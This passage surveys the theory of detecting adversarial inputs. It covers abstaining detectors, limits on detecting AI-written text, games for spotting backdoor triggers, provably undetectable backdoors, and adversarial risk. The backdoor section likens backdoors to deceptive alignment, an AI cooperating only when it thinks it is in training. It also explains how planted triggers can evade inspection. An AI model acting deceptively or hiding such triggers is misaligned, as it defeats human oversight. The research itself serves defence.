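Under this constraint, the adversary needs at most two kinds of input for its best attack, unless the defender can do no better than flagging at random. One is rare enough to meet the required distance, and the other is common enough to avoid suspicion. The defender therefore needs to consider only a limited number of attacks and can find the best flagging probabilities by linear programming.

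For example, suppose 90% of normal inputs are common, 8% uncommon and 2% rare, and the ceiling on false alarms is 5%. A detector that doesn't randomise can flag only the rare inputs. With Λ measured in bits (using logarithms to base 2), the worst-case miss rates are:

| Minimum distance Λ | Without randomising | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 35% | 22% |
| 3 bits | 100% | 57% |

At 4 bits, the best randomised detector flags every rare input and 37.5% of the uncommon ones. At 3 bits, the adversary can send only uncommon inputs. The detector that does not randomise misses all of them, while the best randomised one flags 63% of rare inputs and 47% of uncommon ones.

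In simulations with 50 possible inputs and a 5% ceiling, El-Yaniv and Nisenson found a similar pattern. Both kinds of detector were ineffective when Λ was small, and randomising reduced the miss rate considerably until Λ became large enough. Randomising doesn't always help, though. In one of their examples, 16 inputs have a probability of 5% each and one has 20%, Λ is 3 bits and the ceiling is 20%. The defender can then do no better than flag a fifth of everything at random.

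When the defender has only a sample of normal data, El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest generating artificial attacks, spread evenly over the regions around the sample, and training an ordinary classifier to separate them from the sample. With enough data, this method finds the low-density regions. However, the defender cannot determine Λ from normal data. The defender has to assume that attacks will differ from normal data by at least Λ, and the guarantee does not cover an adversary who can imitate normal users more closely.

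### Refusing to classify

A detector can also abstain, leaving the input to a human reviewer or a cautious default. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) use abstention to get a guarantee against arbitrary inputs. The adversary can know the detector's training data, classifier and algorithm, and the algorithm makes no random draws that would need to be kept secret.

The defender trains a classifier on n labelled examples from a distribution P, then receives a batch of n unlabelled test examples, any number of which the adversary may have replaced. The defender sees the whole batch before deciding which examples to classify. This is essential because an adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can send thousands of copies. Each copy looks normal alone, so the defender can notice the problem only from the cluster.

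Suppose the training data contain no attacks and the attacks occupy an unknown interval on a line. The defender can abstain in any stretch that contains more than k test examples and no training examples, and treat everything else as normal. The attack interval contains no training examples, so the defender makes at most k mistakes.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, looks for other classifiers in the same class that agree with the first one on all the training data but disagree with it on more than a share ε of the test examples. When it finds one, the detector abstains wherever the two disagree, and the search continues among the remaining examples. Each step removes more than a share ε of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε steps. When the search ends, the first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining examples. Otherwise the search could have continued with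 the true rule, which is in the class and agrees with the training data. Since the detector never abstains on a training example, it rarely abstains on new examples from the same distribution.

For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the share of the test batch that the detector gets wrong and the share of genuine examples from P on which it abstains are at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

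With d = 10, 100,000 examples in each set and 99% confidence, this limit is 5.9%. The defender can lower the error limit to 1%, but this raises the abstention limit to 35%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors of order √(d/n) are unavoidable for some classes, compared with roughly d/n when test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

The 5.9% limit on abstentions applies to genuine examples from P. The abstention rate on the whole test batch can be higher by up to the share of examples the adversary has replaced. If it replaces half the batch, the detector may abstain on more than half. An adversary whose attacks make up less than 5.9% of the batch could also get all of them through without violating the error limit.

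The guarantee also requires that each input have the same correct label in training and testing, and that some rule in the class make no errors. If the best rule is wrong 2% of the time on both sets, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions will both be below 5%.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters and found one misclassified example of each. Half of the test set was thousands of copies of these examples, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides whether to abstain without looking at the test data, got 77% of this set wrong. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell test examples from training examples and abstained on those that were clearly from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rarely abstained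 on ordinary letters. These results depend on the threshold, and the experiment showed only that a good one existed.

Rejectron also needs a subroutine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be very slow for some classes of classifiers. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses polynomial regression instead. If the detector may abstain on a share η of normal data, its error on the test examples it accepts is at most (λ + training error)/η, where λ is an extra term from the analysis. For example, if λ and the training error add up to 0.1% and the detector may abstain on 5% of normal data, the error is at most 2%.

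*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that accepting or rejecting a whole batch is equivalent to deciding on each input separately if the method has to work for every training distribution. It leaves open whether this holds for a single known distribution. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, so that a system trained to imitate an expert stops when its surroundings start to behave in unfamiliar ways.

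### Abstaining on one record at a time

In 2023, Surbhi Goel and colleagues proposed a model for detectors that must decide on each record immediately, without waiting for a batch. Ordinary records come from a fixed distribution, and the adversary can insert any number of others. The detector labels each record or abstains, then receives the correct label, but is never told which records the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary records.

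If the detector knows the distribution of ordinary records, abstention almost eliminates the difference between VC and Littlestone dimension. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a detector that makes at most d·log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and abstains on at most two ordinary records in expectation. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 32 mistakes, even if the adversary inserts nearly all the records and the scores have unlimited precision.

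For thresholds, the detector tracks the number 1 + Tp, where p is the probability that an ordinary record falls in the gap where the right label is still unknown. When a record arrives, the detector calculates what this number would become under each possible label. If both results are more than three-quarters of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger number, so a mistake always reduces the number by at least a quarter. The number starts at no more than 1 + T and can't fall below 1, so the detector makes at most 32 mistakes. An adversary who keeps sending records from the middle of the gap soon makes it so narrow that the detector abstains on everything inside, but by then ordinary records rarely fall there.

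This detector needs to know the ordinary distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that without this knowledge, for some classes of VC dimension 1, a detector's mistakes and wrongful abstentions must add up to at least order √T. In the paper's construction, the run consists of about √T blocks with different distributions. Only one block, chosen at random, contains ordinary records, and nothing in the data reveals which. The labels in each block give any prediction a roughly 1/√T chance of being wrong until the detector has seen one particular record. Abstaining is no better, because the record being judged has the same chance of being ordinary.

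Yu and Blanchard gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension d without knowledge of the distribution. Its errors are of about order T^(3/4) when the two kinds of error are balanced. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no method can do better in general. The constants are still large. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, their balanced bound is about 650 mistakes, compared with 32 when the distribution is known.

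Both results assume an adversary who fixes all the inserted records in advance. For adversaries who react to the detector, the known methods cover only classes with extra structure, such as linear classifiers. The bound for a linear classifier with p measurements includes a term of order p⁵(log T)⁵. Even with two measurements and 10,000 rounds, that term is about two million, ignoring constant factors, so the bound is informative only for far longer runs. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class of finite VC dimension has a comparable guarantee against such adversaries.

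The model also assigns no penalty to abstaining on an inserted record. Blanchard and colleagues motivate this with processors that guess a program's next step to save time. A processor that abstains just waits, so an attacker can't make it slower than one that never guesses. On a fraud team, however, someone has to review every record on which the detector abstains. An adversary can give the team a million records to review by inserting them in the doubtful range, without causing any counted errors.

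## When is detection impossible for any detector?

No detector beats guessing against an adversary who can reproduce the normal distribution exactly. Even when the adversary's data differ from normal data, detection can be impossible in practice because finding the difference would take more computation than anyone can do.

### A ceiling for detectors of machine-written text

Researchers have debated the information limit mainly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Here, human writing is the normal data and machine-written text comes from the adversary. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived an upper limit on how well any detector of such text can perform.

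They measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector that gives each text a score has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. The curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, then

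AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

This holds because the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. The best conceivable curve therefore starts at a detection rate of TV, climbs in a straight line to 1, and stays there. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula.

At a distance of 0.1, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.595, barely better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of about 0.55. A university can catch 90% of machine-written essays with 1% false alarms only if the distance is at least 0.89. The best detector reaches the ceiling for some pairs of distributions but not for others. In the three-symbol example from the beginning, the distance is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.755, but the best detector's AUROC is 0.695.

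The formula is proven, so the dispute is over how small the distance is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as language models improve. They trained small neural networks on artificial sequences of three tokens (words or parts of words), for which they could calculate the distance exactly, and it fell as the networks got larger. For real text, they sorted tokens into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The estimated distance again fell as the models got larger. But this grouping discards most of the differences between texts, so the full distance can be much larger and might not follow the same trend.

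*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and calls detection "a transient phenomenon" that lasts only until models approximate human writing well enough.

### More text from the same source

A defender can often collect more than one text. For example, a platform that suspects an account of being a bot can look at hundreds of its posts. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues used this point to answer Sadasivan and colleagues in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). If the posts are independent, the distance between a human's collection and a machine's tends to 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows, at the rate given by Chernoff's exponent. Detection is then possible with enough posts for any nonzero distance between single posts.

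Chakraborty and colleagues put the required number of texts at order 1/δ², where δ is the distance for one text, but this is the order for the hardest case. At a distance of 0.1, about 920 independent texts are always enough to bring the sum of the two error rates below 1%. Only 44 are needed if the machine writes like a human nine times out of ten and otherwise produces something no human would write.

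In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the machine's output lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still did better on longer texts.

The sentences of one essay are not independent, though. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for sentences that depend on one another within a topic, under which detection is still possible but needs more text. Other kinds of dependence can rule it out. Suppose a machine writes nine out of ten essays exactly as a human would, and the rest in an obvious style of its own. The distance for a single essay then cannot exceed 0.1, however long the essay is, though more essays would help. Schnell (2026) makes the general point in *Who Wrote This?* that extra text never makes the best possible detector worse, but that its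 error need not approach zero without further assumptions.

Schnell also argues that the two 2023 papers don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the two distributions get closer, and Chakraborty and colleagues describe what a defender can do with whatever difference remains. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that detection would be impossible if the distributions were identical, but they think this is unlikely because human writers vary so much.

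### An unknown writer

That variety can also work against the defender. Both 2023 papers compare one known distribution of human writing with one known distribution of machine writing. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university with a single essay in front of it usually does not know how that particular student writes. If no student may face a false-alarm rate above α, the detection rate cannot exceed

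α + δ\*,

where δ\* is the distance between the machine's writing and that of the student who writes most like it. With α at 1% and δ\* at 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of machine-written essays. Better language models would lower δ\* further, but the problem would remain if they never improved at all.

Garland also gives an average version. If 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the machine, a detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must flag at least 75% of those students' honest essays. That is at least 7.5% of all honest essays.

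These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the distances. To show that they are plausible, Garland cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 human-written essays by non-native speakers of English. But the detectors may have been poor, and Garland acknowledges that a classifier's failure to separate two kinds of text doesn't prove that they are close. Schnell compares this experiment with a later one by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from a standardised graduate admissions test. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native speakers.

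A university can avoid Garland's limit by collecting other evidence, such as drafts, an oral defence or earlier work by the same student. Schnell calls this changing the experiment. An examiner can choose follow-up questions that a student and a machine would answer most differently. A watermark, a statistical pattern the developer builds into a model's output, moves the machine's distribution away from the human one. The total variation limit still applies in each case, but to distributions that are further apart.

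### Text that a machine wrote and someone altered

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, locate the exact point at which editing makes detection impossible. Their model is additive contamination by an adaptive adversary, who replaces each of the machine's tokens with probability ε. Let r be the largest factor by which the machine favours any token in any context, compared with a human writer. If there are several possible human writers, r is the factor for the one who brings it lowest. Detection is impossible if ε is at least

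1 − 1/r.

In the example of the monitor that sorts records into ordinary and odd, odd records make up 40% of attack data and 10% of normal data, so r is 4 and the boundary is 75%. An attacker who replaces 75% of the records with ordinary ones leaves exactly 10% odd, as in normal data. If the attacker replaces fewer, more than 10% remain odd. Li and colleagues prove that below the boundary, a set of clipped likelihood ratio tests, similar to Huber's, brings both error rates to zero as the text gets longer.

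This boundary can be misleadingly high. If the machine is 100 times as likely as any human to use one particular word, detection remains possible until editors replace 99% of the text. But if the word is rare, the detector may need far more text than anyone has. The theorem also assumes that each source's choice of the next token depends on a limited number of previous ones, which excludes the machine that picks a style before each essay. To build the tests, the defender also has to know the possible human writers and the level of editing.

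### A game with a hidden trigger

Sometimes the defender has to judge a classifier that someone else supplied. A bank might buy a program that approves or rejects loans, and the supplier might have altered it to approve one particular application that it should reject. Such an alteration is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is the trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study when a defender can recognise the trigger as it arrives.

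They model the problem as a game. Both sides know the class of classifiers that the attacker may use, and the attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker, having seen the trigger, chooses an altered classifier from the class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
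4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original classifier with a fresh random input, or the altered classifier with the trigger. The defender has to work out which.

Here ε is a share of inputs and is unrelated to contamination. The defender can read the whole classifier and draw any number of additional inputs from the distribution. The defender's confidence is the probability that it wins against the best attacker, so a confidence of 1/2 is no better than guessing.

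The order of the first three steps is essential. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely codes, and each classifier in the class accepts exactly one of them. The attacker commits to an original classifier before the trigger is drawn, so the trigger is almost certainly a code that the original rejects, and the altered classifier has to accept it. A defender who raises the alarm whenever the classifier accepts the code the defender received wins about 99.9% of the time, because the original accepts only one random code in 1,024.

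If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing the original, it could pick the original that accepts the trigger and an altered classifier that accepts some other random code. The two would differ on only two of the 1,024 codes. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a classifier that accepts a random code, along with an unrelated code that the classifier almost certainly rejects, so the defender could only guess. The attacker would in effect have removed a backdoor from the original instead of adding one. An attacker who could choose the trigger would have the same advantage.

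### How small a change can the defender catch?

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC·ε)),

where VC is the VC dimension of the class and Θ(VC·ε) stands for VC·ε up to a constant factor. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. Once ε is well above 1/VC, the best defender may do no better than guessing.

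The defender does this by labeling some random inputs with the classifier it has received and using these examples to predict what the answer on the suspicious input should be. If the classifier was altered on very few inputs, it will usually label all the examples as the original would. The prediction then tends to match the original's answer, which on the trigger is the opposite of the altered classifier's.

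A prediction can go wrong because one of the examples is an input on which the classifiers differ, and so is wrongly labelled. It can also go wrong when every example is labelled correctly. Using more examples makes the first error more likely and the second less likely. The defender therefore uses about 1/(5ε) examples, which keeps the chance of including a wrongly labelled one to at most a fifth. It repeats the procedure many times with new examples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the classifier. Wrongly labelled examples affect only a minority of the predictions, so they almost never change the result.

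Voting can't eliminate errors that occur even with perfect examples, because most predictions may be wrong on the suspicious input. A method published by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth in 1994 keeps the probability of such an error, averaged over random inputs, to at most VC/m with m − 1 examples. Because this bound is an average, an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that is hard to predict, which is another reason the trigger has to be random.

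With enough votes, the proof guarantees the defender a confidence of about 1 − 15·VC·ε. If the VC dimension is 10 and ε = 1/100,000, the guaranteed confidence is 99.85%. If ε = 1/300, it drops to 50%, which makes the guarantee useless.

No defender can do much better, because the attacker can use a shattered set, meaning VC inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose ε is 1/VC. The attacker makes these inputs equally likely, labels them at random to get the original classifier, and flips the label of the trigger to get the altered one. The altered labels are just as random as the original ones, so the defender cannot tell which classifier it received.

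For a smaller ε, the attacker can give all but one of these inputs a probability of ε each and give the last one the rest. The defender then has to guess only when the draw picks one of the rare inputs. In the example with a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of one in 100,000, this limits the defender's confidence to about 99.996%.

### Enough information, but not enough time

The running time of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's prediction method grows exponentially with input length. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what an efficient defender can do, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of losing. They require success only when ε is small enough, because otherwise even unlimited time would not help.

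If an efficient algorithm can learn every classifier in the class from examples, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method, so efficient learnability implies efficient detection. The reverse is not true. For example, in one class of classifiers, each classifier takes its answers from its own part of a huge table of random bits. No efficient algorithm can learn one of these classifiers from examples, because the answers follow no pattern. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered classifier to choose and the defender wins automatically. Christiano and colleagues extend the example by letting each classifier have one listed exception. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the exception.

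Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after k questions receives a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is below one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The defender raises the alarm if the tree asks 20 or more questions about the input.

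This works because the two trees give different outputs on every input that follows the trigger's path in both trees. If that path has k questions in the original tree and k\* in the altered tree, these inputs make up at least 1/2^(k + k\*) of the total. That share can't exceed ε, so k + k\* must be more than 40. In the original tree, less than 0.1% of inputs follow a path with 20 or more questions, because the tree has 1,000 leaves and each leaf that deep receives at most 1/2^20 of inputs. The trigger's path in the altered tree must therefore almost always have more than 20 questions. The defender wins at least 99.9% of the time by following a single path through one tree, which is far faster than learning the tree.

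The opposite holds for general Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. Circuits of moderate size can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a given length. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every such circuit, even if the attacker changes the answer on just one input.

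One assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient program can obfuscate circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win the same game. Suppose the inputs are 100 bits long and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension is then at most a million, while one altered input is about 10⁻³⁰ of all possible inputs, so the predict-and-vote method would almost never fail. The defender therefore has enough information to win, and the cryptographic assumptions imply only that it can't use that information in a reasonable time. Whether efficient detection is possible for simpler circuits,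 with only a few layers of operations, is an open question.

### A backdoor without its trigger

The defender in this game sees the trigger, but a bank that inspects a loan classifier before using it does not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about this harder problem. In both, the backdoor has a secret key, whose holder can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input slightly.

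If one-way functions exist, a malicious supplier can plant a backdoor with a secret key in a classifier from any training method. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. Testing the classifier on more examples therefore won't reveal the backdoor, although someone who reads the classifier's code may notice something suspicious.

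The other result holds even if the defender has the classifier's complete description and its training data. For certain simple neural networks with random components, no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier with a backdoor from one without, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The supplier can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the correct training data and following the prescribed method.

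Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is an obstacle to certifying a classifier as robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change its answer. Even if a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers, a supplier could undetectably replace one with a classifier that is vulnerable on every input.

The defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input removes the effect of small changes. But the defender has to know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and more averaging makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how much averaging to expect can design the backdoor to need a larger change.

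### Where real systems depart from the theorems

The impossibility results show that some attack defeats every efficient defender, but a given attacker may not be able to carry it out. The defender may also know more than these models allow. Christiano and colleagues note that in their proof for circuits, someone with the construction's secret key could easily find the trigger. Similarly, a company that trained its own classifier has the training data and a record of the whole process, which may make up for the classifier being hard to read.

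Other differences between the game and practice favour the attacker. A real attacker usually chooses the trigger, so isn't bound by the rule that makes detection possible in the game. The limit on ε may also be unrealistically strict for large classifiers. If the class has a VC dimension of a billion, the proof guarantees 99% confidence only when the altered classifier differs from the original on fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion. Ordinary testing might find larger changes more easily, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The defender also needs fresh inputs from the right distribution, and that distribution may have changed since the classifier was built.

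Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, a hypothetical failure in which an AI system cooperates only when it recognises that it is in training. The cooperative system corresponds to the original classifier, and an input on which the deceptive system misbehaves corresponds to the trigger. They point out that the analogy does not extend to the trigger's randomness, because a deceptive system's design and training would determine where it misbehaves, rather than a random draw.

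They are therefore wary of relying on predict-and-vote here. The method learns normal behaviour from the suspicious system's own answers, and a similar learning process supposedly produced the deception. They see more promise in methods that, like the one for decision trees, examine how the system arrives at its answer. Such a method might detect a mechanism that is active on the trigger and inactive on almost all other inputs, but they have few examples of such methods.

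## Does the bound hold for a classifier that has actually been trained?

Developers train a detector on a finite sample, choose it from a limited family of functions, and minimise a loss that is easier to work with than the error rate. Each of these steps can make the detector perform worse than the ideal one described by a minimax bound. Researchers have worked out how much worse in some cases, mostly for adversaries who make small changes to individual inputs, such as changes to the pixels of a photograph.

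### Adversarial risk

A classifier's ordinary risk is the probability that it gives the wrong answer on a random input. Its adversarial risk is the probability that an adversary can make it give the wrong answer by changing the input within a perturbation set, usually all points within some distance r of the original. For an input X with correct label Y, the adversarial risk of a classifier f is

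R(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ Y for some x′ within distance r of X ).

The correct label stays the same after the change, which is reasonable only if r is small.

Suppose a fraud monitor gives each record a score. Normal scores follow a bell curve centred at 0 and fraudulent scores follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds of record are equally common. A detector that flags scores above 1 is wrong 15.9% of the time. Now suppose an adversary can alter both kinds of record, as in Huber's model. If it can move any score by 0.5, the error rate rises to 30.9%. If it can move any score by 1, the error rate rises to 50%.

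Pydi and Jog's *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* connects this definition with the older theory. Moving every record by at most r is equivalent to replacing each distribution with another from a class around it. The paper proves that the upper probabilities of this class form a 2-alternating capacity, which Huber and Strassen used to find least favourable pairs. With r = 0.5, the least favourable pair in the example is two bell curves centred at 0.5 and 1.5. No detector has an error below 30.9% on that pair, so the threshold of 1 is the minimax choice.

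When the two classes are equally common, the lowest adversarial risk is ½(1 − D). To find D, we match each normal record with a fraudulent one so that as many pairs as possible are within 2r. D is the share of pairs that are more than 2r apart. The adversary can make the records in any other pair identical by moving both to their midpoint. In the example, D is 68.3% when r is 0, where it equals the total variation distance, and 38.3% when r is 0.5. The adversarial risk can be zero only if every normal record is at least 2r from every fraudulent one.

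### Too little data, or the wrong network

Finding the minimax threshold required knowing both bell curves. In practice, a developer has only a sample and often trains a neural network on it to minimise the average worst-case loss over the perturbation set. In *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023) compare the network's adversarial risk, measured by that loss, with the lowest risk that any sufficiently smooth function or any network in the family can achieve. They call the difference the adversarial excess risk and bound it by the sum of two parts.

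The generalisation error comes from training on a sample instead of the whole population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The approximation error arises when the family of networks does not contain the best function, and more data cannot reduce it unless the developer also enlarges the family. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier bounds covered only the generalisation error because they assumed that the family contained the best function.

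Liu and colleagues consider networks whose output changes by at most K times the change in the input, which limits how much an adversary can change the output. With the hinge loss, a standard training loss, the average worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by at most K·r, which is 0.1 when K = 5 and r = 0.02. But the limit also prevents the network from representing some functions well. Raising K reduces this approximation error but requires a larger network, which increases the generalisation error.

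With the best balance and a small enough r, the bound on the excess risk shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

n^(−s/(2d+3s)),

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of measurements in each input, and s is the smoothness of the target function, roughly the number of derivatives it has. If s is 2, halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with two measurements and about 8,200 times as much with ten. With 784 measurements, the number of pixels in a small 28 × 28 image, it takes about 10²³⁷ times as much. These are upper bounds, so trained networks may do far better, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an image classifier.

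The slow rate comes mainly from limiting the network's steepness, not from the adversary. For predicting a number with squared-error loss, with d = 10 and s = 2, halving the bound takes about 180 times as much data. The known bound for networks with limited steepness and no adversary shrinks at the same rate. Without a limit on steepness, halving the bound takes only 11 times as much data.

Liu and colleagues need further assumptions to bound error rates rather than training losses. One is that, for every input, the probability of an attack given that input is at least a fixed distance from 50%. Their bound then includes a term proportional to r that does not shrink with more data.

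### The best rate any method can achieve

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that some such extra term is unavoidable in general. The result covers any method of learning a classifier and allows inputs with evenly balanced labels. It measures excess risk from the lowest error possible without an adversary, so damage that even the ideal robust classifier would suffer counts as excess.

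The damage depends on how much data lies near the classifier's decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues define the boundary susceptibility probability as the chance that a random input is within r of a point where the classifier gives a different answer. They prove that the adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of the ordinary excess risk and this probability, and at least half that sum.

Following every detail in the data therefore makes a classifier more vulnerable to attack. Suppose that fraud is slightly more likely than not in a narrow band of scores, while normal records predominate on both sides. Flagging the band creates two new boundaries, which expose a share of the data roughly equal to r, the distance the adversary can move a record. Ignoring it avoids this exposure but adds ordinary errors, about h^(s+1) for a band of width h, where s is the smoothness. Bands narrower than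 r^(1/(s+1)) are therefore not worth flagging. With s = 1 and r = 0.01, that width is 0.1, or ten times r.

The rates also depend on how many inputs have evenly balanced labels. Take a single measurement with s = 1, and suppose the share of inputs whose attack probability is within t of 50% is at most proportional to √t. The lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee is then of order

n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4).

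With r = 0.01, the second term is about 0.032. If we ignore constant factors, the first term is the same size at 1,000 examples, so collecting much more data than that hardly helps. The second term would remain even if the developer knew the distribution exactly.

With several measurements, the function may be smoother in some directions than in others. The first term depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, but the second depends only on the roughest direction. If few enough inputs have balanced labels, the second term is proportional to r.

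Liu and colleagues found that their upper bound on ordinary error grows with r. This suggests, but does not prove, that accuracy and robustness conflict. Zhang and colleagues prove that they do for some values of r. In the single-measurement case with r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but a method that also achieves the best possible rate for ordinary error can do no better than order n^(−1/3). Both tend to zero as n grows, and at a million examples they differ by a factor of just 1.8, ignoring constants.

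Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier that achieves the best rates without being given the smoothness, although it still needs r. They tried it on data from 569 breast tumours, using three measurements rescaled to between 0 and 1. They trained it and four other methods to resist changes of up to 0.08, then tested all five on changes of 0 to 0.08. Over 100 random splits of the data, the new classifier had an average error of 6.4%. Two common ways of training neural networks against attacks gave 6.8% and 7.0%, and two nearest-neighbour methods gave 8.9% and 9.6%. The test used the same kind of change as the training, so these figures don't show how well the methods handle other kinds.

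### A low training loss with a high error rate

The error rate is hard to minimise directly because a small adjustment to a network usually leaves every answer the same, which doesn't show what adjustment would reduce the errors. Developers therefore minimise a substitute called a surrogate loss. The network gives each input a score, and the detector flags inputs with positive scores. If t is the score for an attack and minus the score for a normal record, the answer is correct when t is positive. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), penalises wrong answers and correct answers with t below 1.

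A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. Without an adversary, the hinge loss and many other convex losses are consistent. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss is consistent for every data distribution once an adversary can alter the inputs.

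Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, give a short version of the counterexample. Normal and attack records are equally common and have the same distribution on a disc, and the adversary can move any record to any point on the disc. The best possible detector is wrong half the time, which a detector that always gives the same answer achieves. A network that scores +0.01 at the exact centre and −0.01 everywhere else is wrong every time, because the adversary moves normal records to the centre and attack records away from it. Yet its average hinge loss is 1.01 and the lowest achievable is 1, so a developer watching the training loss would think the network was nearly optimal.

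With evenly balanced labels, a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, where the adversary can most easily change the answer. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that, under mild conditions on the loss φ, this is the only obstacle. A loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some t satisfies

½φ(t) + ½φ(−t) < φ(0).

No convex loss meets this condition, but the ρ-margin loss does. It falls in a straight line from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = ρ and is flat on both sides. In the disc example, the bad network has a loss of 1, and the constant detector has a loss of ½ if its scores are at least ρ from zero. With this loss, a network's adversarial error exceeds the minimum adversarial error by no more than its training loss exceeds the minimum training loss. But the loss is flat for wrong answers, so gradient-based training gets no direction for improving them. The theorem covers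 a developer who reaches the minimum loss, but it does not show how to reach it.

Two earlier papers reached more negative conclusions. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) ruled out convex losses for linear classifiers, using calibration, a pointwise version of consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) extended this result to networks with one layer and concluded that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the data. Meunier and colleagues objected to these papers' definition of error, which counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that the ρ-margin loss, which is continuous, is consistent when a zero score counts as predicting one of the two labels and the classifier can be any function.

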